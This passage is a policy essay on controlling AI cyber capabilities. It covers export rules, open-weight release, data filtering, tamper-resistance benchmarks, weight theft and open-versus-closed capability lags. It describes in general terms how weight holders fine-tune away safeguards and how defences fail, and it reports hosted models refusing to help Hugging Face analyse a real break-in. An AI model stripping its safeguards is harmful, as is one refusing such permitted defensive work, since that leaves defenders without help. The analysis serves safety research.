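The government's best argument starts from the "deemed export" rule, which treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless finds the government's case persuasive because export law has always covered intangible technology, and because if officials think a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later.

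But the rule requires a release of controlled technology, and an ordinary chatbot answer does not clearly count as one. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein therefore considers a narrower theory, that an answer supplying such information might itself be a controlled export. This theory fits the danger well because it covers harmful answers and leaves harmless ones unrestricted. It gives much less support to a ban on all foreign use, unless the filters are so poor that any user could get the harmful answers.

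The House of Representatives evidently doubted that existing law covered remote use. On 12 January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a Senate version, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still showed it there in August. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

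The public argument for the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* is mostly about rented chips, but the bill's wording is broader. It defines "remote access" as a foreign person's use, over a network, of any item under American export jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary determines that this use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Export law treats software and technology as items, so the Secretary could probably apply the power to a hosted model. The bill would not require a licence for any particular model. Commerce would have to write those rules and keep two congressional committees informed about the risk, the method and the likely economic effects, but it would not need their approval.

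The definition includes negligent access, and the bill also covers those who provide the access. A provider that was careless about its customers could therefore face civil penalties, though criminal liability would still require the same proof of intent as today. This would give providers a strong reason to check identities, and perhaps to refuse customers they have doubts about.

Any licence that depends on nationality needs a way to establish nationality, which Anthropic lacked in June. Its identity check accepts driving licences, which do not generally prove citizenship. To exclude foreigners reliably, a provider would have to collect better documents from Americans too, and it would still miss a foreigner who used an American's account. In the chip trade, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register already requires applicants for certain licences to list remote users who are based in,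 or belong to companies from, eight places including China, Russia and Iran. A chip exporter can manage such a list far more easily than a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Officials would also have to decide which models need a licence. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools and controlling any model with a sensitive ability. The first approach would spare more harmless users but require officials to keep track of every rival model. The second is easier to administer but could cover nearly every frontier model. Hoefer takes seriously the argument for the second approach, that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. That argument is weaker for hosted models than for released weights, because a provider can close access later, although it cannot recall answers it has already given.

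### Who gets shut out

Such barriers may do the most harm to honest users in poorer countries or countries outside America's alliances. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, so a hospital's security officer there cannot qualify, whatever documents they send. Elsewhere, a small firm with good staff may lack the money for the certificates and audits that help applicants reach the higher tiers, though a government-backed attacker can pay for them.

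The companies can reply that these barriers restrict only a small part of what their models do. OpenAI lets people outside the Daybreak regions keep using ChatGPT, and Anthropic says nobody needs special approval to review code or fix known flaws. Anthropic accepts identity documents from most countries, and individual researchers can apply for its lowest tier. Small testing firms without the usual accreditation can also apply to Anthropic if they have been registered for a year and employ at least two qualified testers.

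Excluded users can also benefit indirectly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, which anyone can use for free. A fix to a widely used program protects a clinic in a country without access to the model as much as a bank in New York, provided the clinic installs it.

This reply is convincing for common software but weaker for programs that only one country uses, such as a local tax or hospital system. Approved defenders abroad have little reason to examine such programs, but an attacker with a borrowed account may have good reason to. Providers could reduce this problem by letting trusted local bodies vouch for applicants, as the Ukrainian government did for Starlink terminals. Anthropic already accepts membership of FIRST, a worldwide association of teams that respond to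 cyberattacks, as proof when testing firms apply. Also accepting hospitals and utilities that a member team vouches for would help many of them, but not those in countries where the provider refuses to operate or the government runs the hackers.

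## What control is left after a model's weights are published?

A weapons maker that a provider turns away can download an open-weight model instead, and so can a hospital. Neither needs an account, and the model's developer will probably never know they have it. The developer therefore has to do most of what it can to prevent misuse before it publishes the weights. Afterwards, it depends on courts, websites and the companies that run the model for others to limit misuse.

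### What publication ends

According to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, close accounts, update safeguards or withdraw the model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August, it published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that later reached more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could not have recalled the downloaded copies.

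Anyone who holds the weights can also remove safeguards that the developer added late in training. These safeguards may still deter people who would misuse a model only if it were easy. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models the economics of release by assuming that sophisticated attackers remove the safeguards and some casual misusers give up. This is plausible, but Commey did not measure how many give up.

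Honest users may want open weights because, as the institute notes, no provider can change or withdraw them, which makes them a dependable base. A developer that offers this assurance cannot also keep a kill switch to use against a militia that downloads the same files.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares the measures that remain. Its researchers give their highest ratings to filtering the training data, which can make a model less dangerous, and to audits with full access to the model, which show how dangerous it is. They describe these ratings as best guesses. The institute also helped run the main experiment on filtering, so it isn't a neutral judge of that method.

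### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to discuss a virus may still contain a lot of information about it. Filtering the training data is meant to keep dangerous material out of the model.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model received the unfiltered text. For the others, a program first searched every document for words from a list, such as "pathogen". The strict filter removed every document containing at least two of these words, or 8–9% of the total. With a gentler filter, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The checking used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

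To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. Always picking the longest answer on the original test would score 46%, against 25% for guessing at random. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a harder version in which the model could not compare the answers. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge was no worse.

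O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the kind of text the filtering had removed, for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted learning it for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

This is the best result so far for any safeguard on open weights, but 10,000 steps is not a high barrier. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the training text may be harder to get than the computing power. The fairly harmless documents and questions in their experiment had cost other researchers over $200,000 to prepare, and dangerous material would presumably be harder to collect. If so, filtering would hinder an amateur much more than a state laboratory, which can use its own records.

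A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered the questions well when given a summary of the relevant research. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker could both retrain the model and supply such information.

Later work suggests that filtering could become more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual words and phrases, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole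 documents only made it as bad as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth. The model filtered by words and phrases scored roughly at chance on two medical exams but did not get noticeably worse at biology. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. But even the largest was tiny by current standards, so the trend may not hold for models a thousand times its size.

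OpenAI had less success filtering the training data for gpt-oss, a model meant for release. It filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had received the full amount, and found that the two did about equally well on biology. A model can learn a lot from half of a very large data set, so this result is consistent with the other experiments. It also shows that a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data means little without details of what it removed. Casper and colleagues complain that developers rarely publish them.

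Filtering training data probably suits biology better than other weapons uses, because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents. For hacking, Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether a developer can remove offensive skills from a model without also removing defensive ones. Filtering makes little sense for drones, because recognising trucks requires no secret information.

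### Safeguards meant to survive retraining

Other researchers have tried to protect a finished model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called TAR. They start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, and repeatedly simulate an attacker who tries to train it away. After each simulated attack, they adjust the original model to reduce the sum

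*a* × (success of the simulated attack) + *b* × (loss of useful ability),

where *a* and *b* set how much each goal matters. Without the second term, the method could "protect" a model by ruining it. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result against up to 26 kinds of attacker and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of further training.

Casper and colleagues found that inventors of these defences often report that they withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When outsiders test them, even the best defences last only several hundred training steps.

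Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison in *TamperBench*. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, with 40 different settings for each attack on each model. They scored how fully each tampered model complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 1, and counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test. Every model's compliance score was above 0.74 after tampering.

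One of the 21 was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with TAR. Its worst score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's 0.88, so the defence had some effect. But TAR had also cut the model's score on the general test from about 45% to 18% before anyone tampered with the model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Few developers would publish a model that had lost so much ability.

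Some defences did better against a deliberately weak attack. Booster, for example, lowered a Chinese model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. These methods may be useful against low-effort tampering, or against accidental damage when a company adapts a model for ordinary work. Hossain and colleagues mostly tested small models, although two larger ones were just as vulnerable. They also tested only whether models refuse requests, so their results are not evidence against filtering, which removes knowledge.

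### Trying the worst before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can also test whether others could make the model dangerous. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions that the company asked before release. The first was whether somebody could retrain the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether publishing the larger model would add much to what people could already do in biology with other open models.

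Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing power but could not train such a model from scratch. They trained private copies of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then made them as good as they could at biology or hacking. They compared these copies with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High".

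The biology copy beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. On tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than the best version tested of DeepSeek's open R1 model. The hacking copy barely improved on the original. Neither it nor o3 could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" level, and the company published the model.

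The study gives far better evidence than the usual check of whether a model refuses bad requests. But it could have underestimated the danger, because Wallace and colleagues had little specialised training data, used fairly simple tools and did not try putting the filtered documents back. On the other hand, they could not give the competing models the same extra training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release.

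Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the second question. If every developer compares its model only with those already public, small increases can add up to a large one. Ten releases that each add three points would add thirty, though no single release would look reckless. Comparing each model with a fixed danger level avoids this, which is why OpenAI needed both questions.

Test results also go out of date while the weights remain public. In 2025 the copies often failed at hacking because they used their time poorly or stopped too early. Better software for running AI agents might fix some of those faults without any change to the model.

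Few developers have followed OpenAI's example of testing how a model behaves after hostile retraining. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, and only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss reported such a test. Six mentioned some kind of safety filtering, two of them in no more than three sentences. None mentioned training to resist tampering. Some developers may have done more than they documented, but outsiders can't count on that.

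None of the ten mentioned staged release either. In a staged release, a developer first offers the model on its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights later. This would let the developer discover a dangerous use while it could still withhold the weights. The UK institute recommends the practice but gives no figure for how much misuse it catches. Someone who wants to use the model in weapons could avoid detection by waiting until the weights are published.

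### Licences and the reach of a court

A developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but someone has to enforce it. Disputes over Meta's Llama licence go to courts in California. In November 2024, days after the news that Chinese military researchers had built ChatBIT on a Llama model, Meta announced that American defence agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin could use Llama. The contractors needed permission because Meta could have sued them. The Chinese researchers had used the model without permission, and a Californian judgment would have been little deterrent to them. Their project became known only because they had published a paper about it.

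Many open models carry no such ban. Özcan and colleagues point out that the standard open-source licences mainly deal with copyright and redistribution, and do not restrict particular uses. OpenAI published gpt-oss under one of these licences, Apache, and DeepSeek published R1 under another, MIT. A weapons maker that uses either model does not necessarily break its licence.

Even where a licence forbids military use, the developer still has to prove that the weapon contains its model. Statistical tests can show whether one model descends from another, but they require access to the suspect model, which an army is unlikely to provide. Developers can also hide an identifying mark in a model, but Casper and colleagues report that common modifications can make such marks undetectable.

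Licences therefore work best on companies with assets, lawyers and a reputation. That includes most firms that distribute open models or run them for customers.

### Download sites and commercial hosts

Sites such as Hugging Face can refuse to distribute a model if they can identify it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of more than two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025. Casper and colleagues say these sites struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Tracing which models on Hugging Face descend from a banned one would take millions of comparisons with current methods.

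The UK institute expects that ending downloads can still slow a model's spread. It also suggests replacing the model with a safer version so that people lose interest in the old one. Neither idea has much evidence behind it yet, and speed would matter. At 3 million downloads a month, gpt-oss-120b would be downloaded about 700,000 times if a site took a week to remove it, although many of those would be repeat downloads by the same users.

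The use of open models is easier to control when a company runs them for paying customers, because the company can monitor users and cut them off. This control matters most for models as large as Kimi K3, which few people can afford to run privately. It matters much less for small models, which people can run on an ordinary computer with free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio.

European law does not cover these companies well. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on the duties of a developer only if the change is significant. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, that is about 3 × 10²⁴. ChatBIT's fine-tuning, at roughly 8 × 10¹⁸, would have been about 400,000 times too small to count. Gomes points out that removing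 a model's safeguards also takes very little computing power, so the most dangerous changes escape the rule. The Act also exempts systems exclusively for military use.

Liability law may restore some control. Under a new EU directive on defective products, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, a company that sells a modified model could have to pay for harm the model causes. This gives a commercial host a reason to be careful about what it offers, but not a militia that modifies a model for its own use and sells nothing.

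### Leaks and theft

A closed model can also become open against its developer's wishes. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Meta had checked who its users were, as providers of hosted models do, but it had also given every successful applicant the whole model, so one careless or disloyal person was enough to leak it. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed a similar leak by an employee of one of its early customers.

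Stealing an unreleased model from a leading developer would be harder than downloading a published one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, describes 38 ways to steal model weights and defines five levels of security, from the first, which can keep out amateurs, to the fifth, which could withstand the most capable states even if they made the theft a top priority. RAND judged that no company could yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would require help from national security agencies.

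Developers have so far focused on attackers less capable than states. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security measures, mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. One of them limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, for instance, copying a 1.4-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3 in compressed form, would take 16 days. That would give the company time to notice the theft, but the limit would not help if the thief carried the file out on a disk.

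The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to protect their weights against insiders and non-state attackers. It exempts models that are less capable than one already available for download. The exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

The same reasoning limits the value of better security for other models. Commey treats theft, leaks, distillation and rival releases as independent routes to a comparable model, each with a constant chance of success over time. Suppose that an attacker would need five years on average to steal a model, and two years to get something as good by any other route. With both possibilities open, the average wait is

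1 ÷ (1/5 + 1/2) ≈ 1.4 years.

Perfect protection against theft would lengthen the wait only to two years. If the other routes took 20 years, it would lengthen the wait from 4 years to 20. Security is therefore most valuable for a model that is far ahead of everything else.

A stolen model of that kind could be more dangerous than a published one, because its developer may have relied on filters and monitoring that run on the company's servers and aren't part of the weights. Filtering the training data could help too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave documents on dangerous biology out of a hosted model's training data and keep them in a separate library, which only trusted scientists could let the model consult. Someone who stole the weights would then get a model that had never learned the material, and would have to steal the library as well.

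## Does withholding or banning open models prevent proliferation or only delay it?

A developer can keep a model's abilities from others by withholding its weights, but only until someone publishes an equally good model. For hacking, where the evidence is best, this has recently taken about four to seven months. Withholding one model therefore only delays proliferation. Preventing it would require every developer able to build such a model to withhold it, and leading Chinese developers publish theirs.

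### How Kimi K3 did in government tests

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. In between, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its hacking ability and released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve it for any of the flaws, while the best closed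 models achieved it for 20 on average.

The other test was the simulated attack on a company network, which Kimi K3 completed once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models completed six or seven times. The attack had 32 steps, involved about 20 machines and started from a foothold inside the network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

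These results are preliminary. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route to the end.

The testers also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary customer would face those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. The practical gap between Kimi K3 and the American models was therefore probably smaller for a criminal than the scores suggest.

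### A lag of months

AISI had already compared two earlier open models with older closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short hacking tasks and simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026 on the short tasks and Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on the networks. From such comparisons, AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

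Moonshot later launched a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and published the weights in November. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training after the main phase. In December AISI reported that the model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on new simulated networks with stronger security (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

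*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither broke into the hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models had done so. Ten attempts are too few to say whether Kimi or Mythos 5 is better.

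Five months after the US government barred foreigners from using Mythos 5, anyone with enough hardware could download a model that matched it on these tests and cost about $42 per successful attack. Mythos 5 may still be better at other kinds of hacking, such as exploiting browser flaws, where Kimi K3 did badly in July.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot said it had reduced the new model's offensive hacking ability. But the model did not refuse any of AISI's tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it. Either the reduction had little effect on these tasks, or the model was even more capable before it.

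Broader comparisons mostly give similar lags. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind.

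The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these figures also count from a closed model's release. A developer that keeps a stronger model in-house may stay ahead for longer, partly because nobody outside can distil it. AISI also warns against applying its results to other abilities, so they are weak evidence about biology.

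Anyone who downloads a model also needs the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (AI chips) for Kimi K3, according to Commey. At roughly $37,000 each, the price implied by one smuggling case, 64 chips would cost about $2.4 million. A user can manage with fewer chips, or rent them, but a lone amateur may have to wait until a smaller model is as capable.

### Who has to wait

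Whether a few months' delay is worth having depends on who has to wait. Commey considers a developer that has finished a dual-use AI model, and three groups that might use it:

- sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, who can steal it, distil it or find a substitute;
- casual attackers, who use whatever is easy to get;
- defenders, spread across many organisations.

A developer can control access to an AI model, give the model to selected defenders before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none.

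As in Commey's calculation about theft, the chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time, and each group searches independently of the others. If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it is still without one after *t* years is

*e*^(−λ*t*).

Publication ends the wait, so it raises the group's chance of having the ability at that point by the same amount. In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, with a rate near zero for casual attackers, the formula gives:

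| Group | Chance of having the ability if the developer withholds the model | Increase if the developer publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Casual attackers | Near 0% | Nearly 100 points |

In Commey's main result, publication helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, because the attackers would probably have found a substitute anyway. This assumes that attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, and that the AI model is equally useful to both. In another of the paper's examples, defenders find substitutes much faster, and publication adds 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders.

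Publishing is still not necessarily the developer's best choice, because casual attackers gain the most from it. To compare the four policies, Commey also assigned values to the harm from misuse, the benefits of open access and the disadvantage of being unable to recall a model, and tried 2,048 combinations. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, controlled access in 18% and nearly unrestricted release in 7%.

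These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. None of the values comes from measurements. Controlled access came out best in 32% of cases with wider ranges and in 8% with narrower ones. The harm from casual attackers mattered more than the speed of sophisticated ones. Controlled access came out best in 38% of cases in the quarter of the range where casual misuse was worst, and in under 3% where it was mildest. Commey also assumes that more open policies bring larger general benefits, and calls this the most consequential structural assumption.

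The assumption that groups find substitutes independently looks wrong in an important case. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, attackers and defenders could download the same substitute on the same day. After that, they differed mainly in whether they could run it and whether anyone would stop them. A hospital's lawyers may forbid it from using a Chinese model, but a gang extorting hospitals faces no such restriction. A ban on Chinese models would therefore slow many defenders and have little effect on attackers.

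### Does restriction push users out of sight?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative may move the risk elsewhere. People would use forbidden tools secretly, depend more on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers outside Western regulation. Officials would then see less of what these users do. Poorer countries would lose the most, because few can train large models themselves and open models let them adapt ones built by others.

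Gomes cites evidence that people get around restrictions on chips and AI tools. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, despite export controls. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned.

Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions fail to reduce overall use. The smugglers' customers might have bought far more chips if the sales had been legal. An employee who secretly asks a chatbot to write a report also needs much less effort to evade the rules than a weapons developer would, and does much less harm.

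The argument about visibility is also weak for people who run models on their own computers, because their use is already about as hard to observe as AI use can be. If a restriction persuaded them to rent a hosted model instead, officials could learn more. Gomes accepts that supervised cloud services with subsidised access could keep more people in view, though not those determined to evade oversight. The argument applies best to companies that run open models for customers, since a ban would drive those customers to other hosts.

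### The case for restricting the most capable models

Supporters of restriction think a developer should withhold a model when in doubt, because publication is permanent and a withheld model can still be published later. AISI adds that the lag gives defenders time to prepare before an ability becomes available without the developer's safeguards.

The evidence for this view has become stronger in hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report on GLM 5.3, an open model that turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. This was research, but a criminal could use the same method before users received the update. Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek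 V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either of the two Opus models, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

This evidence shows that open models can do dangerous work, but not how much harm a restriction would prevent. That depends on what attackers could get instead. Publishing the only model that has an ability gives that ability to everyone, but withholding a model achieves very little if three open models can already do the same work. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for abilities that no open model has yet, and for biology, because the possible harm is so large.

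Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, raised a broader objection to open models, warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism" (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). OpenAI earns much of its money from hosted models, so it also has a commercial interest in this argument.

### Graded release

Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course in which the more dangerous a model could be, the more evidence of safety its developer must provide before publishing the weights. Most small models could stay open. The researchers note that some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times as large as others, which is a good reason not to apply one rule to all of them.

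This seems to me the most sensible of the three principles, but it has the same weakness as strict restriction. No common standard prevents one company from publishing, with minimal testing, what another judged too dangerous. The proposal also depends on thorough testing and offers little evidence on how much misuse it would prevent.

A test can inform a decision to publish a model's weights only if the developer waits for the result and is prepared to withhold the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was available as a hosted model for eleven days before the weights came out, so this was technically a staged release. By comparison, Commey notes that OpenAI took 264 days to publish the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019. The British and American testers published their results on Kimi K3 only four days before its weights came out. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI published its results when the weights were already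 public.

Test results can also go out of date quickly. Within about three months, Moonshot had trained the base model behind Kimi K3 into a better model, K3.1 Pro. Someone else with the weights, enough computing power and the right expertise could do something similar, so a safety margin should allow for later training.

### The debate in Washington

Kimi K3 alarmed the US government, which believed Moonshot had copied American models and used forbidden chips. In July, *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, described several options short of an outright ban. Commerce Department officials had considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List the year before, which would have effectively blocked American access to their technology without a licence. Officials were also considering public security warnings and limits on government purchases.

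Open models also had official support, from the administration's own AI Action Plan of July 2025 and from two joint international statements. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed open-source AI for the public, though the United States and Britain did not sign. The chair's statement from the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where Moonshot exhibited Kimi K3, endorsed responsible international open-source communities. Neither statement settles what to do about a model that is good at hacking. Özcan and colleagues criticise the Paris text for treating advanced AI like any other kind.

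In September, Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". As of mid-October, the government had still not put Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Zhou describes a mixture of limits on procurement, support for American open models and technical defences by American companies. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing a conversation's history because such edits could help them extract Claude's reasoning.

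In November officials discussed an even milder measure, requiring companies to say on their websites if they used Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim was to discourage such use without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

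The government was also protecting a fragile trade truce. It announced its rule on rented chips on 16 November, the same day President Trump left for Asia expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). For now, the government is trying to make the next Chinese model harder to train, but it leaves American companies largely free to use the current Chinese ones.

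### Whom a ban would bind

An American ban would bind companies that the US government can fine. Airbnb would have to replace Qwen, and American cloud companies would have to stop offering Kimi. A hacking group abroad could keep the models it has and download new ones from a site outside American jurisdiction. A disclosure rule would affect the group even less, since criminals would not disclose which models they use.

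Under the ban, weapons users who cannot afford their own hardware would lose access to American companies that run the models for customers. Some might give up, and others would move to hosts in countries where American investigators have less influence. Gomes's warning is most convincing in this case, because the authorities would lose track of users they could previously have identified.

Withholding or banning open models would also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models in July, it first tried leading hosted models, which refused to analyse the attack because the records contained real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, which also kept sensitive records inside the company. Commey points out that nobody has compared the tools under equal conditions, and an American open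 model might have done the job as well. But in an emergency, a defender needs a model it already has and may legally use.

Allied governments face a similar choice. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as a backup but consider them more politically exposed than people commonly assume. A country that chose Kimi for this purpose could come under American pressure to drop it.

Only the countries where developers train open models can stop the release of new ones. An agreement between the United States and China not to release models above a certain level of danger would have far more effect than a ban by either country alone. But Chinese developers have good reasons to publish. Krywko reports that within days of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscriptions. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines and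 spread it further than Moonshot could alone. Chinese policy also promotes open-source AI abroad. However, Moonshot tried to reduce its new model's hacking ability, which suggests that the company sees some risk in publishing everything it can build.

### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to restrict widely useful software before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, as a munition. The only versions American companies could easily export were weakened ones, usually with 40-bit keys. Such a key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez used idle computers to try these values, and after eight days he could read a message protected by the export version of the Netscape browser.

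Strong encryption spread despite US export controls. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. The government investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Because the controls did not cover printed books, supporters later printed the program's source code, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into a computer. Foreign companies sold strong encryption products that their American competitors could not export. In January 2000 the government removed most of the restrictions.

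The export control, meant to keep foreign messages readable, left ordinary users less secure even fifteen years after it ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

The precedent supports the argument against a national ban, since the encryption rules cost American companies business and hardly hindered determined foreigners. The rules did delay ordinary people's use of strong encryption, which presumably helped intelligence agencies. But the comparison with AI fails in several ways.

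Encryption mainly protects its users, though criminals can use it to hide. Unlike encryption, a capable AI model can break into a hospital's network, so its spread could cause more direct harm than the spread of PGP did.

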